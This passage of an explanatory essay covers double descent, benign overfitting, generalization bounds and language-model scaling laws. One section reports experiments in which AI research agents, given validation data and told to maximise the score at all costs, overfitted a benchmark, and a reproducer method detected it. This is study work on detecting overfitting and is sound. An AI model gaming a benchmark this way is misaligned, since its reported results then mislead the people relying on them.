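The error from noise shows double descent, falling from 11 to 0.11. The total error falls from 11.5 to 3.0 and then climbs back towards 4, because a model with very many features shrinks its predictions almost to zero. The second fall here means only that such a model is barely affected by noise. If the true weights had a squared length of 1, no interpolating model of any size would beat predicting zero.

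Each row of the table is a different problem, since the target uses all p features. We can instead fix one target that depends equally on 1,000 features and give the model only p of them. The missing features then act as extra noise. The total error is 8.7 with 50 features, about 50 with 90, 7.8 with 200 and 3.7 with all 1,000. The largest model now has the lowest error, as in the experiments of Belkin and colleagues, but it is still hardly better than predicting zero.

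The last column of the table, which uses large-sample approximations and the best possible ridge penalty, λ = σ²p/4, has no peak. The peak comes from a fitting method that matches every output, and a well-chosen penalty removes it.

By the same formulas, more data can increase the error. *More Data Can Hurt for Linear Regression* (2019) examines this effect by fixing the number of features and varying the number of examples. With 100 features and no penalty, going from 50 to 90 examples more than triples the total error, from 3.0 to 10.4. With 200 examples, it falls to 1.0.

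### When interpolation is harmless

Interpolation works poorly with independent features of equal variance because the noise and the signal are spread over the same directions. *Benign Overfitting in Linear Regression* (Bartlett, Long and colleagues, 2019) gives the conditions under which the minimum-norm solution fits noisy outputs exactly and still predicts almost as well as possible.

Let v₁ ≥ v₂ ≥ … be the variances of the inputs along their principal directions. Set aside the k widest directions and measure how many directions the rest amount to, in two ways:

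rₖ = (sum of the remaining variances) / (largest remaining variance)

Rₖ = (sum of the remaining variances)² / (sum of their squares)

If all the remaining variances are equal, both are simply the number of remaining directions. If one dominates, both are close to 1. Now let k* be the smallest k for which rₖ is at least some constant times n. When k* is well below n, the excess error due to noise is, up to constant factors,

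σ² (k*/n + n/R), with R measured after setting aside k* directions

The first term is the usual error from estimating k* weights from n examples. The second is the error from fitting the remaining noise with the low-variance directions, and it is small if there are many more than n of them with similar variances. Preserving the signal also requires the total variance of the inputs to be small compared with n times the largest variance. Bartlett and colleagues call interpolation benign when r₀/n, k*/n and n/R all tend to zero as n grows.

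The model with 1,000 equal features and 100 examples meets the noise conditions fairly well, with k* = 0 and n/R = 0.1. But r₀ is 1,000, ten times n, so the model loses the signal.

Suppose instead that the target depends on five features of variance 1, with weights of squared length 4 as before, and that we add 10,000 irrelevant features of variance 0.001 each, still with 100 examples and σ² = 1. The total variance is 15, well below the number of examples, and the noise term is 5/100 + 100/10,000 = 0.06. Together, the irrelevant features act almost exactly like a ridge penalty of λ = 10, the sum of their variances, and multiply the five useful weights by about 100/110. The total excess error is about 0.08, although the model matches all 100 noisy outputs. Least squares on the five useful features alone, which would not interpolate the data, would have an excess error of 0.05.

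For infinitely many directions with fixed variances that fall like 1/(k^α ln^β(k + 1)), Bartlett and colleagues show that interpolation is benign only if α is exactly 1 and β is above 1, so the variances must fall barely fast enough to have a finite sum. The conditions are less strict when the number of directions is large but finite. If the variances fall very quickly and the same small amount is added to each of p directions, interpolation is benign as long as p grows faster than n and the total added variance is small compared with n, though not exponentially small. The example with 10,000 narrow features is essentially this case.

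The minimum-norm solution matters because gradient descent finds it when started from zero in a linear model with more parameters than examples. Other methods favour other solutions, and the conditions for predicting well can change with the solution. *Benign Overfitting for General Norms and Distributions* (2026) recovers the conditions of Bartlett and colleagues for the usual norm. For other norms, such as the sum of absolute weights, it finds that the conditions can be very different for normal and non-normal inputs, so results proved only for normal inputs may be misleading.

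Lavie, Levi and Kahn's review for physicists, *Statistical Properties of Training & Generalization* (2026), distinguishes benign overfitting, which is harmless, from tempered overfitting, where the fitted function is roughly right but clearly worse because it has also fitted the noise, and catastrophic overfitting, where the function is wrong almost everywhere. The networks that Zhang and colleagues trained on partly random labels look tempered, since their error rose steadily with the share of wrong labels. The standard picture of overfitting, a degree-9 polynomial through ten points, has as many parameters as data points (p = n = 10). It is therefore at the interpolation threshold, where double descent predicts the worst result.

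Lavie and colleagues also fitted Legendre polynomials to noisy samples from several targets. Below the threshold, the error depended heavily on the degree, and rescaling the polynomials changed nothing, since least squares finds the same curve either way. Above the threshold, almost all high degrees worked about equally well, but the scaling mattered. With the usual scaling, high-degree curves need larger weights, so the minimum-norm solution fits what it can with low degrees and uses high ones sparingly. The modeller therefore has to choose how to scale the terms instead of how many to allow. Choosing the scaling was much less delicate in their experiment, since a wide range of scalings gave good results.

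### Two ways of adding parameters

Curth, Jeffares and van der Schaar (2023), in *A U-turn on Double Descent*, re-examined Belkin and colleagues' experiments with decision trees, boosting and linear regression. They argue that the horizontal axis of each plot combines two different ways of adding parameters, and that test error begins its second fall exactly where the experimenters switched from one to the other.

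Decision trees are the simplest case. A single tree can't usefully have more leaves than there are training examples, so Belkin and colleagues added parameters beyond that point by averaging more and more full-size trees. Curth and colleagues varied the two settings separately. Test error followed a U or L shape as they added leaves to a fixed number of trees, and it fell and then levelled off as they added trees with a fixed number of leaves. They could move the peak in test error, or remove it, by changing when they switched from adding leaves to adding trees.

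The switch is harder to see in linear regression, because the modeller only adds features. But the minimum-norm solution with p > n features is identical to ordinary least squares on n constructed features, the principal directions of the training inputs. Until p reaches n, each new feature adds a weight to fit. After that, the model always fits n weights, and further features only improve the directions those weights apply to. Curth and colleagues separated the two effects by fitting fewer than n principal directions while adding raw features. This let them move the peak in test error and even produce several peaks. Test error also fell a second time in models that never fitted their training data exactly, so interpolation did not cause the second fall.

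The tree result has some independent support. In *Evaluating Double Descent in Machine Learning*, Comesaña Cimadevila (2025) predicted resistance to the drug isoniazid from the genomes of 500 tuberculosis samples. For a single tree, the squared error fell from 0.137 with 2 leaves to 0.107 with 20, then rose to 0.194 with 500. With 100 leaves per tree, increasing the number of trees from one to 50 cut the error from 0.136 to 0.097. The double descent curve appeared when the number of leaves increased first and then the number of trees. This is one small data set, and the result is not evidence about neural networks.

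Curth and colleagues then proposed a single measure for both kinds of parameter. All these models predict with a weighted sum of the training outputs. The effective number of parameters for a set of inputs is n times the sum of the squared weights, averaged over those inputs. For nearest neighbours, and for least squares at the training inputs, it agrees with the effective number we calculated from covariances. Once a linear model interpolates, it predicts each training output from that output alone, so the number at the training inputs stays at n however many features we add, but at new inputs it can fall. When Curth and colleagues plotted error against the number at new inputs, the whole curve, including the second descent, became U-shaped.

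In our Gaussian example, the number is n times the error from noise, divided by σ². It is 102 for 50 features, 1,000 for 90, 101 for 200 and 11 for 1,000. A model with 1,000 features is therefore about as sensitive to noise as one with 10, whose number is also 11. But the larger model predicts better when the target depends on all 1,000 features, with a total error of 3.7 compared with 4.5 for the smaller one.

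The distinction between old and new inputs also helps explain why statisticians overlooked the second descent for so long. Much of classical theory measures error with fresh outputs at the training inputs. An interpolating model predicts the old training outputs there, so its expected error is 2σ² whatever its size, and the error cannot fall a second time.

### A rival measure of complexity

Allerbo and Schön (2026), in *A Rigorous, Tractable Measure of Model Complexity*, object that the effective number of parameters at new inputs measures nearly the same thing as the prediction error, so a plot of error against it can't show a double descent. The Gaussian example supports this for the error from noise, which is exactly proportional to the effective number. They also object that the effective number describes one fitted function rather than the flexibility of the model, since a flexible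 model can learn a simple function.

Their own measure ignores the outputs and looks at how differently the model treats different inputs. A model turns each input into a list of features. If two inputs get nearly parallel lists, the model can hardly predict one without fixing its prediction for the other. If the lists are at right angles, it can treat the inputs separately. So they define

complexity = 1 − average of cos²(angle between the feature lists of two random inputs)

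The measure is 0 for a model that can only predict a constant, and close to 1 for one that can treat every input separately. It provably rises with the degree of a polynomial kernel and with the number of splits in a decision tree. For nearest neighbours it is 1 − (k − 1)/(n − 1), which falls from 1 at k = 1 to 0 at k = n, where every prediction is the overall average. In our Gaussian example it is 1 − 1/p, so it keeps rising with the number of features p, and the second descent stays where it was.

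One measure of complexity for models whose features change during training, such as neural networks, uses the rates at which the output changes with each parameter. The measure is averaged over the training run, with more weight on steps that reduce the loss more.

When they repeated the earlier experiments, double descent still appeared on the new scale for random features and random forests. It disappeared for neural networks and boosting, because the measured complexity of those models eventually fell as they grew. They also found a possible flaw in the original network experiment. Belkin and colleagues had started each network below the threshold from the trained weights of the next smaller one, but had started those above it from random weights. On the digits, the second descent began exactly where the method changed. But when Allerbo and Schön used random starting weights throughout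 on CIFAR images, error still showed a double descent as the number of hidden units increased, so the change of method can't fully explain the effect.

Their objection is sound against the claim that effective parameters restore the U shape, because that claim is close to true by definition. It doesn't apply to the experiments with leaves and trees, which need no new measure. For neural networks, their own measure depends on the path that training took, so it also partly describes what the model learned, not only what it could have learned. The disagreement is about what a measure of complexity is for. Choosing a model before fitting it requires a property of the model, and on the evidence so far such properties don't always produce a U shape. The effective number can be used to measure how much noise a fitted model passes on to its predictions, but its agreement with the error shouldn't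 count as an empirical finding.

### How often the peak matters

Jeffares and van der Schaar (2025), in *Not All Explanations for Deep Learning Phenomena Are Equally Valuable*, argue that double descent is mostly an edge case. It appears when we plot error against parameter count, but we don't expect it with appropriate regularisation, which practitioners usually apply through penalties, early stopping or the training algorithm itself. They note that it is generally absent from studies of how error changes with the size of language and image models. They still think it is worth studying as a test for general theories of deep learning, and credit it with prompting researchers to re-examine memorisation and the bias-variance tradeoff.

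The best ridge penalty removed the peak completely in the Gaussian example, which supports the point about regularisation. The early-stopping results for deep networks also support it. A modeller who tunes a penalty or stopping time on a validation set may therefore never see the peak.

Large models can fit their training data exactly and still predict well, and we can't tell from the parameter count alone whether a model will. As of late 2026, these facts are less disputed than their interpretation. We know fairly precisely when an exact fit does no harm in minimum-norm linear regression, but we have no comparably complete theory for deep networks. Lavie and colleagues describe a substantial gap between what proofs cover and what works in practice. Research has also moved to new kinds of model, and *Double Descent and Malign Overfitting in Diffusion Models* (2026) is about the type of network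 behind many image generators.

The peak remains a risk when fitting plain least squares with roughly as many features as examples. With 100 examples and 90 features, the fitted model in our example has a training error of only 0.1, a tenth of the noise variance, but an excess error of 10 on new inputs. Dropping features or adding a penalty would help. Collecting ten more examples would lower the excess error only to 4.7.

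## Preferring simple solutions instead of limiting the model

When a model can fit its training data in many ways, its predictions depend on which fit the learner returns. In *Deep Learning is Not So Mysterious or Different*, Andrew Gordon Wilson recommends using a model that can represent almost any function, with a preference for simple functions that still lets the learner choose a complicated one when the data require it. Wilson calls this preference a soft inductive bias, as opposed to a restriction, which rules functions out altogether. On this view, double descent and harmless interpolation are not mysterious, because a large class of functions does little damage if the learner rarely chooses the bad ones.

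### A penalty that rises with the degree

Wilson's main example compares three polynomial models: a quadratic, an ordinary degree-15 polynomial, and a degree-15 polynomial with the penalty

0.0001 × Σ j² wⱼ²

where wⱼ is the coefficient of xʲ. A coefficient on x¹⁵ therefore costs 225 times as much as an equal coefficient on x. The targets were a quadratic, a degree-15 polynomial and the curve cos(1.5πx). Wilson drew between 10 and 100 training inputs from a normal distribution, repeated each fit on 100 fresh data sets, and measured the error on 100 test points.

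The penalised polynomial did at least as well as both the quadratic and the unpenalised polynomial for every target and sample size. It matched the quadratic when data were scarce and the unpenalised polynomial when data were plentiful.

The ridge formula shows how one model can do both. Suppose we rescale the polynomial's terms so that they don't overlap, with s² = n for each. A penalty of λⱼ on the term of degree j then multiplies its least-squares coefficient by n/(n + λⱼ). With λⱼ = 2ʲ, a penalty Wilson uses in a related demonstration, the factors are:

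| Examples n | Factor on the degree-2 term | Factor on the degree-15 term | Effective number of parameters (of 16) |
|---|---|---|---|
| 20 | 0.83 | 0.0006 | 4.9 |
| 1,000 | 0.996 | 0.03 | 10.4 |
| 100,000 | 1.00 | 0.75 | 15.5 |

The effective number of parameters rises as the sample size grows, even though the degree and the penalty stay fixed. By contrast, with the bin models, the modeller had to pick a new number of bins for each sample size.

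The experiment is small, with one input and a single penalty strength that Wilson set by hand. A much stronger penalty would have done worse than the unpenalised polynomial on the harder targets, and a much weaker one would have done worse than the quadratic on small samples.

Wilson also cites evidence from neural networks on problems with a symmetry, such as a molecule whose properties don't change when it is rotated. Networks with only a preference for the symmetry often predicted as well as networks with the symmetry built in, and they did much better when the data were only roughly symmetric. Geman and colleagues had advised modellers to build in the right structure, but this is risky if the chosen structure is slightly wrong. A preference is less risky because enough data can override it.

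### A bound that weights functions unequally

The finite-class bound gives all N functions equal weight, so it gets worse as the class grows. We can instead give each function h its own weight P(h) before seeing the data, with weights that add up to at most 1. The class can then be infinite, as long as we can list its functions one by one.

For one fixed function and a loss between 0 and 1, Hoeffding's inequality says that the true error exceeds the training error by t or more with probability at most exp(−2nt²). Now let t depend on the function, and choose t(h) so that this probability equals P(h)δ:

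exp(−2n t(h)²) = P(h)δ

Solving for t(h) gives

t(h) = √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

By the union bound, the probability that any function exceeds its own limit is at most the sum of P(h)δ over all functions, which is at most δ. So with probability at least 1 − δ, every function in the class satisfies

true error ≤ training error + √((ln(1/P(h)) + ln(1/δ)) / 2n)

If each of the N functions has weight 1/N, the first term is ln N and the bound becomes a one-sided version of the finite-class bound.

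Suppose we divide the total weight on the parities of 20 bits equally among the 21 possible subset sizes, and then equally among the subsets of each size. A parity of two bits gets a weight of 1/3,990 and a parity of ten bits about 1/3,900,000. With 10,000 examples and 95% confidence, the largest gap is 0.024 for the two-bit parity and 0.030 for the ten-bit one, compared with 0.029 for every parity under equal weights. Favouring the simple functions raises the largest gap for the complicated ones only slightly, because the gap depends on the logarithm of the weight.

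We have to fix the weights before seeing the data, but they need not be right. If the true function has a tiny weight, the bound is loose but still valid.

### From weights to file sizes

If functions are written in a code where no codeword is the beginning of another, a function h with a codeword of C bits can be given the weight P(h) = 2^(−C), and the weights never add up to more than 1. Then ln(1/P(h)) is C ln 2, or about 0.69 per bit. The shortest possible code length is the function's Kolmogorov complexity, and the size of any compressed file of the function is an upper limit on it. An ordinary file must also include its own length, which raises ln(1/P(h)) to at most C ln 2 + 2 ln C.

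The calculation is then simple. We train a network in any way we like, compress it, and put the file size into the formula. The software that runs the network doesn't count if it was fixed beforehand. With 50,000 training examples, as in CIFAR-10, and 95% confidence, the limits are:

| Size of the stored model | Largest gap |
|---|---|
| 100 bytes | 0.08 |
| 1 kilobyte | 0.24 |
| 10 kilobytes | 0.74 |
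| 6.6 megabytes | 19 |

If a network with a training error of 5% compresses to one kilobyte, its true error is at most 29%, while guessing would be wrong 90% of the time. The last row is for the small Inception network from the random-label experiment, which has 1.65 million parameters stored at 32 bits each. Its bound on the gap between training and true error is above 1, the largest possible gap, so the bound is vacuous, meaning it gives no information.

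The bound also correctly gives no guarantee for a function that fits random labels. A random label from ten categories carries 3.3 bits, so a function that reproduces all 50,000 labels almost always needs about 166,000 bits, or 21 kilobytes. At that size the limit on the gap is above 1. Wilson points out that description length, unlike VC dimension and Rademacher complexity, can therefore distinguish networks trained on real labels from those trained on random ones.

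### PAC-Bayes bounds

A file usually stores weights more precisely than the predictions require. PAC-Bayes bounds avoid paying for the excess by covering a distribution Q over functions instead of a single function. ("PAC" stands for "probably approximately correct".) The prior P is now a distribution fixed before seeing the data, and the cost of Q is its Kullback-Leibler divergence from P:

KL(Q‖P) = average of ln(Q(h)/P(h)) over functions h drawn from Q

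In the standard form, with probability at least 1 − δ, every Q satisfies

average true error ≤ average training error + √((KL(Q‖P) + ln(2√n/δ)) / 2n)

If Q always picks the same function, the divergence is ln(1/P(h)), which gives almost the same bound as before. If Q is spread out, the divergence is smaller.

Suppose the prior for each weight is a normal distribution with mean 0 and standard deviation 1. Training has set a weight to 0.5, but the network works about equally well if that weight moves by 0.1 or so. We let Q draw it from a normal distribution with mean 0.5 and standard deviation 0.1. The divergence for this weight is 1.9, or 2.8 bits, compared with the 32 bits a file might use to store it. For 1,000 such weights and 50,000 examples, the limit on the gap is 0.14, compared with 0.47 for the 32-bit file. A weight that has no effect on the predictions can keep its prior distribution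 and add nothing to the divergence. However, the bound applies to a network with randomly drawn weights, not to one fixed network.

### Bounds for large networks

Wilson cites a 2022 result by Lotfi and colleagues, who limited the error on CIFAR-10 of a network with millions of parameters to 16.6%, with 95% confidence. Most such bounds apply to a compressed or randomised version of a network. To cover an unmodified one, Bazinet, Zantedeschi and Germain (2026), in *Bound to Disagree*, use a simpler stand-in. The original can be wrong where the stand-in is right only on inputs where the two disagree, so

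true error of the original ≤ true error of the stand-in + rate of disagreement

Estimating the disagreement takes only unlabelled inputs. Bazinet and colleagues tried several kinds of stand-in for ordinary convolutional networks, with 99% confidence:

| Quantity | MNIST digits | CIFAR-10 |
|---|---|---|
| Measured test error of the original | 0.50% | 5.84% |
| Bound using a compressed stand-in | 3.45% | 35.06% |
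| Bound using a PAC-Bayes stand-in | 4.83% | 28.13% |
| Bound using a network trained on a random subset | 1.79% | 17.36% |

An existing bound based on the size of the networks' weights gave limits of more than a hundred million percent, so all of these are a great improvement. But the best result comes from the method that measures complexity least, which trains a network on a random subset of the examples and tests it on the rest. The compressed stand-in for CIFAR-10 takes up only about 30 bytes because it describes a small adjustment to a network already trained on half of the data, and the adjustment improved that network little, if at all. This is valid because the bound uses only the other half, but it means that most of the learning took place in choosing the prior.

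The same method works for language models. In *Non-vacuous Generalization Bounds for Reinforcement Learning with Verifiable Rewards*, Zhu, Alur and Kang (2026) further trained Qwen3.5-4B, a model with four billion parameters, on tasks whose answers a program can check. They counted only the bits needed to describe the change to the model. For each of four subjects, they trained a large set of adjustments, trained a much smaller set to imitate it, and rounded each number in the smaller set to one of five values. The small sets kept 84% to 97% of the large ones' performance and were on average 14,796 times more compressible.

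With 95% confidence, the guaranteed accuracy on new questions was 6 to 11 points below the compressed model's measured accuracy and 9 to 51 points above the original model's. In mathematics, programming and general knowledge, the training sets held about 440,000 to 505,000 examples, and the penalty for new questions was 7 to 8 points. By the formula, that corresponds to a description of about one kilobyte.

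Zhu and colleagues point out that the bound doesn't depend on how the learner found the function. The learner can search with a large set of adjustments and then train a small set to imitate it, and only the small set counts toward the bound. When the researchers trained the small set directly, without a large one to imitate, the guarantee was about 15% lower. The argument requires that the original model was independent of the training questions, which is hard to verify when the questions come from public collections.

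Bounds on a whole language model, without an earlier model as a starting point, are weaker. *Sparse Semantic Dimension as a Generalization Certificate for LLMs* (2026) bases its bound on the number of internal features a model uses. For Gemma-2B, it guarantees a loss of at most 13.60 bits per token, compared with 17.97 for guessing and a measured loss of 6.43. For the smaller GPT-2 Small, the guarantee is 14.84 bits, compared with 15.62 for guessing. The larger model has the better guarantee. *Compute-Optimal LLMs Provably Generalize Better With Scale* (Finzi, Kapoor and colleagues, 2025) also derives bounds that tighten as models grow, provided that the training data grow in step.

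### Why research agents don't overfit reused benchmarks

Description length may also explain why validation sets stay reliable after so much reuse. AI agents that run machine learning experiments adjust each attempt based on the last score, which in theory can lead to overfitting. Roth (2026), in *Why don’t machine learning research agents overfit?*, an article for Amazon Science, argues that the agents' strategies are too compressible to contain memorised validation data. *What Fits (Into Few Tokens) Doesn't Overfit* (Bertran, Roth and Wu, 2026) reports the experiments.

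The experiments covered eight tasks, including image classification, language modelling and predicting income from census data. An "explorer" agent edited a training program, trained models and received a validation score for each. Whenever it reached a new best score, a second agent wrote a summary of the strategy in at most 32 or 64 tokens, which are words or pieces of words. A third agent, the "reproducer", got the summary and the training data, but no validation data, code or record of the search. All three agents were copies of Anthropic's Claude Opus.

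If the explorer's gains had come from quirks of the validation set, the reproducer should have lost them. But with a summary of only 32 tokens, the reproducer came within 5% of the explorer's result, or beat it, at 38 of 41 checkpoints. Reproducers with an empty prompt only matched the explorer's first attempt, so the summaries did carry information. In one language-modelling run, the explorer had made about 30 unusual choices, yet performance held up with a 16-token summary. It dropped sharply at 8 tokens, when the summary no longer had room for the batch size and two other settings.

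In a second experiment, Bertran and colleagues limited the explorer's feedback after each attempt to whether the model had beaten the previous best. On all eight tasks, this explorer did at least as well on held-out data as explorers that received full scores.

This version also has a guarantee, because the researchers allowed at most 50 attempts and 7 improvements. The first attempt always counts as an improvement, so there are about 14 million ways to place the other six among the remaining 49 attempts. With the training data and random seeds fixed, each of these histories leads to one model. The finite-class bound therefore applies with N equal to 14 million, and with 5,000 validation examples it limits the gap to 4.7 points. A sharper inequality for error rates lowered this limit to between 0.6 and 2.5 points on the five classification tasks, where the measured differences between validation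 and held-out accuracy were at most 1.9 points.

To check that the method can detect overfitting, the researchers deliberately caused it by giving explorers the validation data and telling them to maximise the score at all costs. At 38 of 102 checkpoints, the validation result was more than 10% better than the held-out one. Reproducers with 128-token summaries failed to match any of these 38 checkpoints, and also failed to match 6 of the other 64.

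This is good evidence that ordinary agent research uses little information from a validation set. But the overfitting in the test was blatant, and subtler kinds might be harder to detect. A reader who didn't already know the field would also need more than 32 tokens. Claude Opus has presumably read many papers that report results on CIFAR-10's standard test images, and both the validation and the held-out images came from that set. If years of reuse had biased the field's common knowledge towards those images, both scores would be inflated, and comparing them would not reveal it. This concern applies less to the income and gene-expression tasks, and the gene-expression data were artificial.

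### What a guarantee leaves unexplained

A bound can prove that a compressible network predicts well, but it doesn't explain why training produced one. Wilson reports that larger networks often end up more compressible than smaller ones, and calls the reason an open question. One proposal is that as a network grows, the weight settings that fit the data and tolerate small changes vastly outnumber the others. Wilson supports this with an experiment in which researchers drew weights at random until the training loss was low. The resulting networks predicted about as well as conventionally trained ones. But the training method can matter too, as Caruana and colleagues found with conjugate gradient.

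In 2019, Vaishnavh Nagarajan and Zico Kolter raised a deeper problem with bounds that hold for many functions at once. In a simplified version of their example, each input has one signal coordinate, equal to 0.2 times the label (+1 or −1), and a million random noise coordinates whose squares sum to about 32. We train a linear classifier on 100 examples with one step of gradient descent from zero, which makes its weights proportional to Σ yᵢxᵢ.

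The classifier's output multiplied by the correct label is positive when the answer is correct. On a new example, the signal contributes 100 × 0.2² = 4 to this product and the noise contributes a random amount with a standard deviation of about 0.3, so the classifier is essentially never wrong. But if the sign of the noise in the 100 training examples is reversed, the classifier gets all of them wrong. The weights store each example's own noise, so the reversed noise contributes −32, and the total is about −28.

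The reversed sample is as probable as the original, so any collection of samples with more than half the probability must contain both a sample and its reverse. For nearly all samples, uniform convergence requires a limit on the gap that holds for every function that training might return. Here that limit can't be much below 1, although the classifier's true error is almost zero.

Giving classifiers unequal weights doesn't help. Hoeffding's inequality works in both directions, so if we halve δ for each direction, t(h) also limits how far the training error can exceed the true error. If both limits hold for 95% of samples, then for at least 90% they hold for both the sample and its reverse, and t(h) for the learned classifier must be close to 1, whatever weights we chose. Removing the million noise weights gives a classifier that has a very short description, still makes no training errors,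 and gets a tight bound, but that bound applies to the simplified classifier, not to the one we learned.

This helps explain why so many published bounds cover compressed models or stand-ins. Wilson answers that compressed networks often predict nearly as well as the originals, and that some recent bounds for language models with billions of parameters don't rely on compressing them into a smaller space. Nagarajan and Kolter's example is also artificial, although they found the same behaviour in trained neural networks. The example shows that this kind of bound can fail completely for a learner that predicts well, but not how often this happens.

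### When the preference is wrong

A poorly chosen preference makes the learner's predictions worse, whereas poorly chosen weights in a bound only make the bound loose. Suppose the target consists only of the degree-15 term in the rescaled polynomial, and the penalty on that term is 2¹⁵. The learner then needs n = 32,768 examples to recover half of the coefficient, while a model with just that one term would have an expected excess error of σ²/n at any sample size. The target is still in the model class, but the penalty makes the learner underfit on small samples.

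Wilson discusses an example from Christopher Bishop's textbook *Pattern Recognition and Machine Learning* (2006). Bishop compared polynomials of different degrees by marginal likelihood, which is the probability that a model would produce the training data if its coefficients were drawn at random from its prior. A polynomial of intermediate degree scored highest. According to Wilson, this happened because the prior was the same for every coefficient, and a high-degree polynomial with coefficients drawn from such a prior seldom resembles real data. If the prior had favoured smaller coefficients on higher powers, a polynomial of arbitrarily high degree could have scored highest.

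Polson and Sokolov (2025), in *Bayesian Double Descent*, likewise argue that VC dimension misses much of what matters because it ignores the prior. But they go too far in concluding from one example that using a very large model gives "a good model for free". They fitted polynomials to 20 noisy points from sin(5x) and found that degree 50 predicted better than degree 20. Degree 20 is about where the error peaks, so it is easy to beat, and they report that the best of the smaller models had degree 5.

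No preference suits every target, because the weights it assigns to possible solutions can't add up to more than 1. Wilson's case for simplicity therefore depends on evidence that real data tend to be compressible, such as the results of Goldblum and colleagues.

### Is this still a mismatch?

The limit on the gap depends on the weight of the function the learner picks, so the popular account is wrong to treat a large class as a danger in itself. If we want to add another class, however rich, to a weighted class, we can halve all the existing weights and give the other half to the new functions. This adds only ln 2, or 0.69, to ln(1/P(h)) for each of the old functions. For a one-kilobyte model and 50,000 examples, that term is about 5,560, so the limit on the gap stays at 0.24.

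The balance between fit and complexity remains, however, and it still depends on the amount of data. Compare a one-kilobyte model that has a training error of 10% with a two-kilobyte model that has one of 5%:

| Training examples | Bound for 1 kilobyte, 10% training error | Bound for 2 kilobytes, 5% training error |
|---|---|---|
| 50,000 | 34% | 38% |
| 500,000 | 17% | 16% |

The shorter model has the better guarantee with the smaller sample, and the longer one with the larger sample. The number of bins behaved the same way. Structural risk minimisation gives every function in a class the same penalty, and Wilson regards it as a narrower way of expressing a soft preference.

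So Wilson's view keeps the careful form of the mismatch account, in which capacity should suit both the target and the data, but measures capacity separately for each function. A target is complex for a learner if it needs a long description under the learner's preferences. The modeller can choose the model's size less carefully, but still has to choose which functions to prefer and how strongly, and usually tunes the strength on a validation set.

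## Capacity and data in language models

A laboratory can't tune the size of a very large language model on a validation set, because a single training run costs too much to repeat. Instead, researchers train many small models, fit a formula to their errors, and use the formula to choose the size of the large one.

The error here is the loss from pretraining, the stage in which a model learns to predict the next token of a huge body of text. Raschka (2026), in *Pre-training is (still) not plateauing*, explains the calculation with the sentence "I really like chocolate". We give the model the first three words and take the negative natural logarithm of the probability it assigns to "chocolate". The loss, also called log-perplexity, is the average of these values over all tokens. A loss of 2 means that the correct token typically gets a probability of e^(−2), or about 14%.

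### A constant and two falling terms

Hoffmann and colleagues fitted the best-known formula in *Training Compute-Optimal Large Language Models* (2022). They trained over 400 models with 70 million to 16 billion parameters on 5 to 500 billion tokens, and modelled the loss as

loss = E + A/p^α + B/n^β

where p is the number of parameters, n is the number of training tokens, and the other five symbols are fitted constants. Lovelace, Belardi and colleagues (2026), in *Prescriptive Scaling Laws for Data Constrained Training*, read E as the unpredictability of language itself, the second term as the cost of a model that is too small, and the third as the cost of too little data.

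The three terms in Hoffmann's formula seem to correspond to noise, approximation error and estimation error. The bin model's error had the same three parts, σ² + L²/(12m²) + σ²m/n for m bins. But its last term grows with m, whereas Hoffmann's data term doesn't depend on p. Under Hoffmann's formula, a larger model is always better for a fixed body of text, so the formula cannot represent overfitting. It gives a best model size only because computing power is limited.

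The other two terms match less exactly than their names suggest. The size term is estimated from trained models, so it can include optimisation error as well as approximation error. E is an extrapolation to infinite size and data, and its value changes with the fit. Nobody has measured the true unpredictability of text. Size and data may also not have separate effects. *Skaling* (2026) fits a formula in which they interact. On one large collection of runs, its prediction error was about half that of Hoffmann's formula within the fitted range and about a third of it for larger models, but it was hardly better for the most distant predictions.

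### Splitting a fixed budget

Training takes about C = 6pn arithmetic operations, so a fixed budget forces a choice between size and data. If we substitute n = C/(6p) into the formula and set the derivative with respect to p to zero, we get

αA/p^α = βB/n^β

At the best split, the two shortfalls are equal after each is multiplied by its exponent. *Evaluating the Robustness of Chinchilla Compute-Optimal Scaling* (2025) points out that if the exponents are equal, the best ratio of tokens to parameters is the same at every budget. With α = β = 0.35, that ratio is 20 when B is about 2.85 times A.

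Hoffmann and colleagues recommended roughly that ratio, and trained a model called Chinchilla with 70 billion parameters on 1.4 trillion tokens. But their published constants don't lead there. In *Chinchilla Scaling* (2024), Besiroglu and colleagues refitted the formula to data recovered from the original paper:

| Fit | E | A | α | B | β |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Published in 2022 | 1.693 | 406.4 | 0.339 | 410.7 | 0.285 |
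| Refit of 2024 | 1.817 | 482.0 | 0.348 | 2,085 | 0.366 |

For Chinchilla's budget of 5.9 × 10²³ operations, the published constants give 41 billion parameters and 2.4 trillion tokens, or 59 tokens per parameter. The refit gives 73 billion and 1.3 trillion, which is 18 per parameter and close to the model that Hoffmann and colleagues built. The table shows three ways to spend that budget, using the refitted constants:

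| Parameters | Tokens | Size term | Data term | Loss |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 17.5 billion | 5.6 trillion | 0.132 | 0.045 | 1.994 |
| 70 billion | 1.4 trillion | 0.081 | 0.075 | 1.974 |
| 280 billion | 0.35 trillion | 0.050 | 0.125 | 1.992 |

The bottom row is close to Gopher, an earlier model with 280 billion parameters. The difference of 0.02 matters because, by the same formula, a well-proportioned model could match the result in that row with a little over half the compute.

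Even the refitted constants are uncertain, particularly B. *Ambiguous Fits* (2026) describes the usual fitting procedure, which starts a search from each of 4,500 combinations of constants and keeps the best result, because different combinations can fit about equally well. *Problems with Chinchilla Approach 2* (2026) reports that the constants also change depending on whether the fit uses the losses or their logarithms. The recommended split between model size and data is more reliable than any single constant.

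### Practice since 2022

The ratio of 20 tokens per parameter is best only for minimising the loss with a fixed training budget, as *Agentic Large Language Models* (2026) stresses. A company also pays to run the model after training, and larger models cost more to run. The 17.5-billion-parameter model in the table has 320 tokens per parameter and a slightly higher loss than Chinchilla, but it needs about a quarter of the compute for each token it produces. For this reason, according to Patel and Han's *Pretraining progress is mostly coming from data* (2026), the leading models are now up to 100 times "overtrained" by Chinchilla's standard.

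The constants also depend on the text and the training recipe. Patel and Han trained small models with combinations of recipes and text collections published from 2019 to 2025, and compared them by benchmark scores because losses on different texts aren't comparable. Better data reduced the compute needed for the same performance by a factor of 12, and better models by a factor of 3.7. Patel and Han warn that data quality may matter less for large models, which have spare capacity to fit mediocre text.

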